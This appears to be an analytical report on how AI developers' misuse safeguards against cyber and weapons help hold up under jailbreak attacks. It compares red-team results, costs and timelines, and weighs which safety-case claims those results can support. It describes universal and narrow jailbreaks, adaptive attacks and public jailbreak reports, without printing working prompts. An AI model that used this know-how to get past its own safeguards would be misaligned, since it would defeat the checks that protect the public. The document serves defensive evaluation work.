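# What safety cases should promise about AI misuse safeguards that may be broken within hours

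## What misuse safeguards are and which documents vouch for them

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops or hinders a user from getting harmful help from an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build their strongest safeguards against help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers mostly leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and put barriers between it and the user. Removing it would be simpler, but vaccine researchers and network defenders need much of the same knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that filtering all of it out of the training data would severely degrade models for science, medicine and security.

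These barriers work only while the developer runs the model on its own machines and users reach it over the internet. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can run a copy elsewhere and easily disable the barriers. Developers treat theft of the weights as a separate problem with its own security measures.

### One request and the layers it meets

When a person with little programming skill asks a chatbot to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the first safeguard is the model's refusal training. During training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, so it ordinarily declines this one too. But refusal training changes the model's behavior without removing its knowledge, so an unusual prompt can sometimes still get the answer. How often this happens varies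 a good deal between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, the new model refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%.

The next safeguard is the classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For the two more capable models in the GPT-5.6 family, OpenAI added a classifier that monitors the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while composing a reply. If they look like the start of something harmful, the system pauses the text on the user's screen until another check clears or blocks it.

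Anthropic arrived at a similar design, partly because its first classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a cheap probe of the model's activations screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. This reduced the added cost to about 1%.

Requests for ransomware are easy for a classifier to judge, but requests to find flaws in software are harder because defenders make them every day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company handles this uncertainty by setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this extra blocking the "safety margin". A larger margin stops more attackers but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. For Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, Anthropic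 made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

Developers also search past conversations for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, which can expose a would-be extortionist who has already gotten an answer. These offline checks can use larger models than the live ones because nobody is waiting for a reply. If an account is flagged repeatedly, OpenAI may watch it more closely, move it to a stricter setting, cut off the sensitive capabilities, or suspend or ban it. A ban may shut out a legitimate defender, since attackers and defenders ask similar questions, as OpenAI concedes.

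Developers use identity checks mostly to give verified users more access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security professionals more help than the public gets, but still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. Anthropic went further and released the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to a small group of trusted partners. Fable 5 is therefore safer to release almost entirely because of its safeguards.

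Developers call this stacking of imperfect layers "defence in depth". How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Two layers that each miss one harmful request in ten together miss one in a hundred only if their misses are unrelated. If the same trick defeats both, they miss one in ten, as a single layer would. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the two.

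### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. For example, a cookery website's chatbot might be forbidden to give out dessert recipes. A prompt that gets it to reveal the recipe for lemon tart and nothing else is a narrow jailbreak, because it unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of requests without being redesigned for each, so the same method would work for cakes, ice cream and anything else on the forbidden list. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, such as a prompt that yields a fruit salad recipe the website's owners had blocked just to be careful.

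Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because of how they expect an attack to go. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a trick that unlocks one answer would be of little use. The assumption may be wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats for which a little guidance is enough. The assumption also applies poorly to cybersecurity, where a single output can do great damage. Under Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, a previously unknown, critical flaw in widely used software can therefore raise the rating even if the technique that exposed it is narrow.

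Anthropic describes a continuous spectrum from narrow to universal jailbreaks, so every test has to set a cutoff. In one of the company's public challenges, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got answers to all eight forbidden questions. OpenAI tried a method on longer tasks only after its outside testers had succeeded with it on "multiple examples." A statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak therefore means little until the developer says how many requests a method had to unlock and how good the answers had to be.

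Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises a model that nobody can jailbreak. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks will likely exist for any model, and Anthropic says full robustness is probably impossible.

### Frameworks, system cards and safety cases

The public learns about safeguards mainly from three kinds of document, which developers write at different moments and for different readers.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which protections. It covers models that do not exist yet. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually test whether a new model crosses a capability threshold and, if it does, add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk, called residual risk, is acceptable. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently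 minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold for such harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This threshold doesn't specify how likely such an incident may be before the company holds a model back, so the meaning of "sufficiently" remains open. The people at a developer who decide whether to release a model work from its framework, and regulators and critics can hold the developer to it.

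A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Of the documents that vouch for safeguards, it has the widest readership, including customers, researchers and journalists. The card for GPT-5.6 is 80 pages long, and about ten of those pages cover safeguards against severe misuse, after chapters on health advice, hallucination and bias. Cards also change after launch. OpenAI expanded the alignment part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to state that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anyone quoting a card should therefore note the date of the version.

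A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. AI developers borrowed the idea from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and railways. Its natural readers are people who must accept or reject the risk and want to check the reasoning, such as senior decision-makers, regulators and outside reviewers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns a different danger, a model that covertly works against its developers, but the reviewers' criticisms would apply to many documents about misuse. They found no definition of the system, no risk target and no quantitative summary of residual risk. They also wanted the developer to list the conditions under which the case no longer holds and the events that should reopen it.

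*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that AI developers tend to write a safety case after the model is built, to justify releasing it, while in older industries a safety case accompanies a system through its whole life. I think this difference matters for safeguards that an outsider may break within hours of launch.

In practice the categories overlap. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report is much like a safety case, since it describes how an attack might go and the layers of safeguards against it, then argues from test results that those layers meet the company's standard. But the public copy is redacted and the fuller version stayed inside the company, so outsiders have a less complete argument to judge than Anthropic's decision-makers had.

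### Claim, argument, evidence

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, break a safety case into claims, the evidence for them, and the arguments that connect the two. A small piece of one, adapted from their examples, might run:

- Claim: the model does not help a beginner find security flaws in the software of a power grid.
- Argument: finding flaws in our test programs takes the same skill as finding them in real software, so a model that does badly on the tests would be little help to an attacker.
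- Evidence: on those tests the model scored no higher than an apprentice in cybersecurity.

The middle line is the one to question, because if the test programs are unlike real software, the claim can be false even when the score is accurate. Goemans and colleagues want the author to write down such assumptions, along with "defeaters", the specific ways the evidence might fail to support the claim.

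This example is an inability argument, which claims that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Goemans and colleagues define inability as holding even without any safeguards, so a jailbreak does not refute the argument. Better tests might refute it, as might new tools that make the model more capable.

Once a model does well on the tests, the developer needs a safeguards argument, that users cannot reach the capability even though the model has it. The evidence for this comes largely from red teams, people or programs that attack the system so that the developer can fix its weaknesses. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out this kind of case for Google DeepMind. Its main weakness, they write, is that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. They propose compensating for this by giving the red team advantages,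 such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They also acknowledge that red teaming measures how hard a capability is to reach, and that turning this into an estimate of overall risk needs more research. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) attempts to make that estimate.

### The change in 2025

Until the spring of 2025, the leading developers mainly argued that their models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the stronger protections it calls AI Safety Level 3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not required them. OpenAI took the same step on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate a web browser and other software for its user, and Google DeepMind and xAI followed in August. The AI Lab Watch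 blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* traces this sequence. Its author doubts that the companies' tests had ever supported the earlier claims of inability. On the new claims about safeguards, the author found that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence and Google DeepMind almost none.

Developers first adopted these safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. When a model's abilities are uncertain, a safeguard failure may lead to no harm. By September 2026, that reassurance no longer applied in cybersecurity, where OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding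 each step.

### A few testers, then everyone

The evidence for a safeguards argument comes mostly from before launch, when few people have access. For GPT-5.6, four private red-teaming organisations began work on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on 9 July. The red-teamers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including live feedback on what the classifiers flagged. OpenAI also ran more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested the same safeguards, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected more to surface.

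According to ITPro, Anthropic reported before launching Fable 5 that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had produced no universal jailbreak. Ten thousand users who each spend six minutes trying to get round a refusal also add up to 1,000 hours, and a popular model can attract that many in an afternoon. Most of their attempts are clumsy and far less useful than an expert's. But the crowd also includes experts, tries ideas the testers never had, and continues after the testing contract ends.

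## How long safeguards have held under expert and public attack

Expert testers have repeatedly broken the misuse safeguards of leading AI models within hours, including, in 2026, safeguards that OpenAI called its most robust yet. Published results range from a break in ten minutes to no break at all. Much of that variation comes from differences in who attacked, what help they had and what they counted as a break, so anyone who cites a figure in a public claim needs those details too.

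### The record up to 2025

In February 2025, Anthropic put its Constitutional Classifiers, an early version of the classifiers that now guard its models, on a public web page and invited anyone to get past them. Participants had ordinary user access and had to make the model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying over seven days. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. We can't tell from the total hours how long any successful participant needed, because it combines the work of experts and beginners. But since the challenge ran for seven days, a safeguard built for a narrow subject lasted at most a week against a motivated crowd.

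GPT-5's safeguards appeared to fail faster. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and within a day the security company NeuralTrust reported getting it to explain how to make a petrol bomb. The testers had the same access as any customer and counted one forbidden answer as a break. This is evidence of a narrow jailbreak, but not much evidence about OpenAI's strongest GPT-5 safeguards, which it built to block help with biological and chemical weapons.

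Some public reports contain even less information. That same week, a well-known jailbreaker who posts as Pliny the Liberator announced that they had broken gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reproduced the post, which listed methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, the nerve agent VX and malware. The post didn't include how many requests the author had tried or whether anyone had checked the answers. Checking matters because a correct recipe for VX would be alarming, but a fluent, wrong one looks much the same in a screenshot.

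Government testers have measured this more carefully. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The institute's experts tried to find a universal jailbreak for each model that would unlock help with biological misuse. The older model took them ten minutes because it still had a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

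This is the best evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers only biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. The UK AI Security Institute found safeguards outside biology much easier to break, and some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The institute doesn't name the two models, so they may come from different companies, which could explain part of the gap.

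More capable models were not reliably harder to break. When the UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them. By the time of its report, it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

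### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

In April 2026, the institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The jailbreak produced forbidden answers to every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent, using tools over many steps.

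OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times and gave the institute a new version to check, but a configuration problem in that version kept the institute from verifying that the final safeguards worked. Other outside testers had also found jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked all the serious ones they had verified. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but it doesn't show how long a skilled team would have needed to find another.

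The tests of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, come closer to answering that. Each time the institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the safeguards and the institute attacked again. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. Before launch, OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported.

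The fact that jailbreaks were found repeatedly matters more than how long any one took to find. If GPT-5.6 had had only a few weaknesses, later rounds should have taken longer or found no jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't give the number of rounds or how long each one took, so the later jailbreaks may have been harder to find, but the fixes clearly hadn't eliminated them all.

A universal jailbreak doesn't necessarily get past safeguards on every task. OpenAI tested the best one from its automated searches on CyberGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0%, so they still stopped most of what the model could have done. After further fixes, that attack's success rate fell to zero.

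The closeness of 83.0% and 83.6% suggests that a jailbroken model can still be useful. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of only 7.7% of its performance on biology and science benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks, although it lost about 40% in a preliminary test on an agentic task.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

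OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, look better. Four private red-teaming organisations attacked the model through a connection that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well. For cybersecurity, the testers measured this on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI, none of the organisations found a qualifying jailbreak.

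OpenAI's own red team found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. This team could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. It also tried the cyber jailbreaks reported against earlier models, and none of them produced a qualifying exploit.

So OpenAI had made progress against known attacks, and attackers with less inside information did worse than those with more. But the card reports no jailbreak test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had broken both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Without that test, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better safeguards rather than a change in who was attacking.

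SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November. Throughout the assessment, every version with the full production safeguards refused a benchmark of requests for help with evading biological screening (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

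SecureBio also tested an early version with the biological classifiers switched off, and it rarely refused. The model's own refusal training therefore provided little of the protection on this task, and someone who got past the classifiers would have met almost no resistance. Testing only the complete system would have missed this weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. These results cover refusals on one benchmark and don't show how long the safeguards would withstand someone trying to break them.

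### Four flagship models under the same attacks

Each result so far involves a different combination of model and attacker. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, tried to avoid this by running the same attacks against four companies' flagship models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the GPT-5.6 family. FAR.AI ran the tests in the weeks beginning 29 June and 13 July 2026.

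The team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The researchers sent the attacks through the same APIs that paying customers use. Their 360 test requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these fields.

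Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Of the 500 the red-teamer chose, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, so an experienced person using this toolkit could expect a chosen combination to work on Grok about three times in four. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini.

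Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol yielded a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's public summary, estimates that finding one by this method would likely cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

That figure is a statistical lower bound. When 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, so an attacker might succeed after several hundred more attempts. It also reflects the amount of searching needed with FAR.AI's toolkit, and a better method might be much cheaper. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the clean result as "not a certificate of safety."

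The scoring also errs towards missing jailbreaks. When the researchers compared their automated graders with human judgments on 600 responses, the graders missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted about 2% of the failures as successes. An attack that worked on 70% of the requests in every field would not have appeared in the totals.

The leaderboard is most useful for separating models that fall to low-effort, recycled attacks from models that don't. It also shows that a newer model can be weaker in some fields. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four fields Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more. A developer can't assume that an earlier model's results apply to its successor, even when the successor has clearly improved in one field.

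### Why the figures are not comparable

GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks on the leaderboard, but the UK AI Security Institute had found them in every round of its own tests. Both results can be right, because Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks written in advance, while the institute's experts could change their approach after every failure. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because these would have been too expensive to run at that scale, though they note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

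Adaptive attacks can also beat Anthropic's classifiers. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tried Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method, with 25 harmful biology prompts. Depending on the model, between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges got past the classifier. The three models were older than Fable 5, so the result doesn't directly apply to it, but it is a good reason not to treat Fable 5's clean score on fixed attacks as evidence about adaptive ones.

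The main measurements of time differ in other ways too:

| Target | Attackers | Access | What counted as a break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 339 members of the public | Ordinary | One method for all eight questions | Broken within seven days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | A security company | Ordinary | One forbidden answer | Broken within a day |
| Two unnamed models, 2024–25 | UK AI Security Institute | In partnership with developers | One method for many biology requests | Ten minutes; over seven hours |
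| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Test requests supplied by OpenAI | One method for all the cyber requests | Six hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Extensive inside information | One method for many cyber requests | Broken in every round, often within hours |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | FAR.AI | Ordinary, with fixed attacks only | More than 75% of requests in one field | No break found |
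| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Four private organisations | Feedback on blocked attempts | Forbidden help with the model's skill intact | No break found |

The institute's testers probably broke the safeguards faster than an ordinary attacker would, because they had inside information. For GPT-5.6, they had live feedback from the classifiers, the reasoning of the system that judged their attempts, and the exact wording of the policy it applied. An ordinary attacker who gets a refusal has to guess which safeguard caused it and whether the next attempt came any closer to working. None of the published tests measures how much time this guessing adds.

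Account bans can also make an attack take longer in real use than in tests. Developers often switch bans off for invited testers, because a ban would end the test. An ordinary customer who sends hundreds of forbidden requests while refining an attack may be banned before six hours have passed. Someone who can easily open new accounts can continue after a ban, but switching accounts still takes time and effort.

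Outsiders outnumber expert testers and can share what they find. Six hours of expert work might take one outsider a month of evenings, or a group of ten an afternoon. Expert hours therefore can't be converted into days after launch without guessing how many capable people will try. FAR.AI's dollar figures and the February 2025 challenge's crowd hours can't be converted without that guess either.

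Tests also differ in what they count as "universal." A method that worked on 60% of cyber requests would have failed in Anthropic's challenge and on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but it might well have passed OpenAI's initial screening for GPT-5.6. That success rate may be enough for an attacker who can rephrase a question after a refusal.

None of these standards measures harm directly. The UK AI Security Institute warns that getting a model to answer doesn't show whether the answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. This applies to the institute's own seven-hour jailbreak and to a screenshot on social media, although the screenshot usually gives readers much less to check.

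### What to assume about the first day, week and month

A developer should expect someone to publish at least one forbidden answer on the first day after release, as happened with GPT-5, because only one of a very large number of attempts has to succeed. Any claim about the safeguards that a single screenshot could disprove will probably be disproved within a day.

A universal jailbreak on the first day is less certain, and the odds depend on the model. If a model does as badly on fixed attacks as Grok 4.5 did, the developer should assume attackers will have one within hours, because even randomly combining known techniques would produce one. For a well-defended model, the institute's results suggest a skilled team could break the cyber safeguards in about a working day. A team without inside information would probably take longer, but there is no good basis for counting on that extra time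 in a safety case. Biological safeguards have sometimes lasted longer, though the best published time for an expert attack on them is still measured in hours.

By the end of the first week, it is safer to assume that somebody has a universal jailbreak, even if nobody has announced one. Participants in the February 2025 challenge found one in that time without inside information, and Anthropic was offering prizes that encouraged them to report it. Someone planning an extortion campaign has reason to keep quiet, so a week without reports is weak evidence that the safeguards are holding. The evidence is somewhat stronger if the developer is searching its own traffic and paying outsiders for what they find.

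For the first month, developers should plan for several universal jailbreaks, including some that appear after earlier ones have been fixed. The evidence for this is weaker, because none of these tests followed a released model for that long. The closest evidence is the repeated breaks of GPT-5.6, which came from unusually capable attackers. However, OpenAI had the institute's reports and was fixing problems as they arose, so conditions were about as favourable as a defender can expect.

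The skill an attacker needs can also fall over the month. In their 2025 comparison, the institute's experts broke the older model in ten minutes because someone else had already found and published the weakness. Until the developer fixes it, a jailbreak that takes a specialist seven hours to discover may take the next person only a few minutes to copy.

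## Choosing the claim: six forms and what would prove each false

A developer that expects outsiders to break its safeguards soon after launch can still make true claims about those safeguards if it chooses the right kind. Six kinds of claim recur in frameworks and system cards. They differ in what evidence would disprove them and in how quickly a public red teamer (anyone who attacks the released model through an ordinary account) could produce it.

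| Form of claim | What would prove it false | How soon a public red teamer could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards prevent misuse | One case of the misuse in question | Within a day if the claim is broad |
| Safeguards are stronger than earlier ones | Equal effort breaks the new system as easily as the old | A few weeks |
| A test found no universal jailbreak | Evidence that a tester did find one | Probably never, since the test records are private |
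| A break costs attackers at least a stated amount | Someone manages it for less | Before spending the stated amount |
| Residual risk is below a stated level | Evidence that severe harm is likelier than stated | Not directly, though a cheap jailbreak can undermine the estimate within days |
| The developer will detect, fix and report breaks by a deadline | A reported jailbreak still works after the deadline | The deadline plus the time needed to find a jailbreak |

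The claims in the last three rows each contain a number. None of the 2026 claims quoted below gives a number for the attacker's costs, the likelihood of severe harm or the time allowed for a fix, so an outsider has little to test them against.

### Claims that safeguards prevent misuse

Two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors from using Astra" to build exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or to attack well-defended targets from start to finish.

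A screenshot of Astra writing ordinary ransomware would disprove a general claim that the safeguards prevent misuse, but not this narrower one. To disprove this one, a red teamer would have to get past the safeguards and then obtain a working exploit against a well-defended system. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra needed less than 12 hours to produce one for a hardened operating system. Someone with a good universal jailbreak could therefore refute the narrower claim within days.

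Broad claims can fail without any jailbreak. In 2025, xAI said that even without filters its models refused almost all harmful requests, answering 0% of them normally and 1% under a jailbreak. But *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* pointed out that the model answered direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. The post acknowledged that xAI might have drawn its forbidden category narrowly on purpose. Without a published definition of "harmful", nobody outside xAI could tell whether the sarin answers disproved the 0% figure. The 1% figure also depends on which jailbreak xAI tried.

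OpenAI's sentence about Astra is also a requirement, but its conclusion in the same article has a different form. The company says it believes the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". One successful attack on a hardened system would breach the requirement but might be compatible with the conclusion. A developer that uses both should say which one its release decision depends on.

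A prevention claim is also uninformative once it has failed, because the reader learns only that misuse is possible, not whether ten people or ten thousand could manage it.

### Claims that safeguards are stronger than before

OpenAI called GPT-5.6's safeguards its "most robust yet", and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust than its predecessors". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (12 June 2026) that its tests had shown Fable 5's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". This comparison is bolder because it includes competitors' models.

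A claim that a newer system is harder to break than an older one can remain true after a jailbreak, because a stronger safeguard can still fail. To refute it, a red teamer would have to put similar effort into breaking both systems and find the newer one no harder to break. That takes longer than demonstrating a single jailbreak. FAR.AI's comparison of four companies' models, for example, involved two rounds of testing in different weeks.

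The choice of attacks can distort such a comparison. On one fixed set of biological jailbreaks, Astra refused 97.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%. OpenAI says the low score is expected because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models. Attacks that worked on the old model therefore mostly fail on the new one, but attackers will also write new prompts for Astra. OpenAI also tested adaptive attackers that it had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra did better against them than its predecessors did. Both tests measured the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in normal use.

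Some comparisons don't measure resistance to attack. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. A developer can achieve that by making a classifier stricter, but a determined attacker might get past it just as quickly. In the same card, OpenAI reports that the model's own refusals of severe biological requests were slightly less reliable than GPT-5.5's, scoring 0.943 against 0.958. "Most robust yet" can therefore be true of the whole system while one layer gets weaker.

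The reader also needs to know how strong the older system was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's frontier safety framework, promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The public broke an early version of those classifiers within a week, so safeguards that lasted no longer against a similar crowd might still satisfy the promise.

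Finally, risk can rise even as safeguards improve, if the model's ability to cause harm grows faster than its safeguards strengthen. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 tasks that required finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. According to OpenAI, Astra solved 86 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. An attacker who gets past Astra's safeguards therefore gains much more than one who gets past Sol's.

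### Claims that a test found no universal jailbreak

In the same June statement, Anthropic wrote, "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak". OpenAI reported a similar result for Astra from four outside red-teaming organisations.

Taken literally, these sentences describe past tests, so a jailbreak discovered the next morning wouldn't make them false. Only evidence from those tests could, such as a tester's report that the developer had overlooked or misclassified. But most readers will take a clean test as a forecast that the safeguards will hold, and a public red teamer can refute that forecast within hours. Anthropic guarded against this reading by adding that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

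A writer can avoid the ambiguity by stating which discovery rates a clean test rules out. Suppose testers discover universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in *t* hours is then e^(−*rt*). For a 1,000-hour test, this chance is about 5% when *r* is 3 per 1,000 hours, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. A clean test of that length therefore rules out rates above 3 per 1,000 hours at the 95% confidence level, but it doesn't rule out lower rates.

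Even a lower rate is a problem because the public spends far more time trying to break the model than testers do. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If one in a thousand of 100 million users spent six minutes trying to break it on launch day, they would spend 10,000 hours in total. If the true rate were 0.3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours, a tenth of the limit from the test, they would find three on average, and the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − e^(−3), or 95%.

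| True rate per 1,000 hours | Chance that a 1,000-hour test is clean | Expected breaks in 10,000 public hours | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 30 | Almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 3 | 95% |
| 0.03 | 97% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 0.05 | 5% |

A model that will almost certainly fail on launch day thus has about a 75% chance of passing the test. The test also barely distinguishes that model from one ten times harder to break, which would pass 97% of the time.

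A longer test helps, but no developer is likely to pay for one long enough before launch to support a promise that the safeguards will survive the first day. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguards have a 95% chance of lasting through 10,000 public hours, a developer would need about 584,000 hours of expert testing in which no one breaks them, or roughly 290 people working full time for a year.

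The calculation depends on several assumptions, and they fail in different directions:

- **An hour of public effort equals an hour of testing.** If a public hour is worth a tenth of a tester's, the 10,000 hours shrink to 1,000 and the chance of a break falls from 95% to 26%. But the right discount is uncertain. Anthropic lists as a goal an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounties combined, which suggests that it doesn't take its own team's superiority for granted.
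- **The rate stays constant.** Testers may use up their best ideas early, so the last 500 hours of a test may add less evidence than the first 500. After launch, the rate can jump when somebody publishes a new technique.
- **Discoveries are independent.** Ten testers who all try the same method for 100 hours have learned much less than 1,000 hours' worth. Members of the public can also build on one another's partial successes.
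- **The system stays the same.** Developers repair safeguards during testing, as OpenAI did for more than a month with GPT-5.6. Only the hours spent on the final version count directly towards a claim about that version.
- **Testers recognise every break.** If the scoring misses a quarter of the real jailbreaks, the limit rises from 3 to 4 per 1,000 hours.

A developer may also have several groups of testers and report only the ones that found nothing. OpenAI avoided this in the Astra card by also disclosing its own red team's successes. But it didn't say how many hours the outside organisations spent, so nobody can do this calculation for their result. It did publish an estimate of 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its automated testing, but there is no known rate for converting these into hours of human effort.

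### Claims that a break is expensive

In the cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI says it tries to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" to find a universal jailbreak. Anthropic likewise said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 "very expensive to produce".

This form suits safeguards that will eventually fail, because it claims that a jailbreak takes a certain amount of effort or money. It is also easy to test once the developer specifies the amount. Otherwise, people can argue over the same result indefinitely. For example, the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. OpenAI could say that hours of expert work with privileged access is considerable effort, and a critic could say that the expense would be trivial to an attacker planning a million-dollar extortion.

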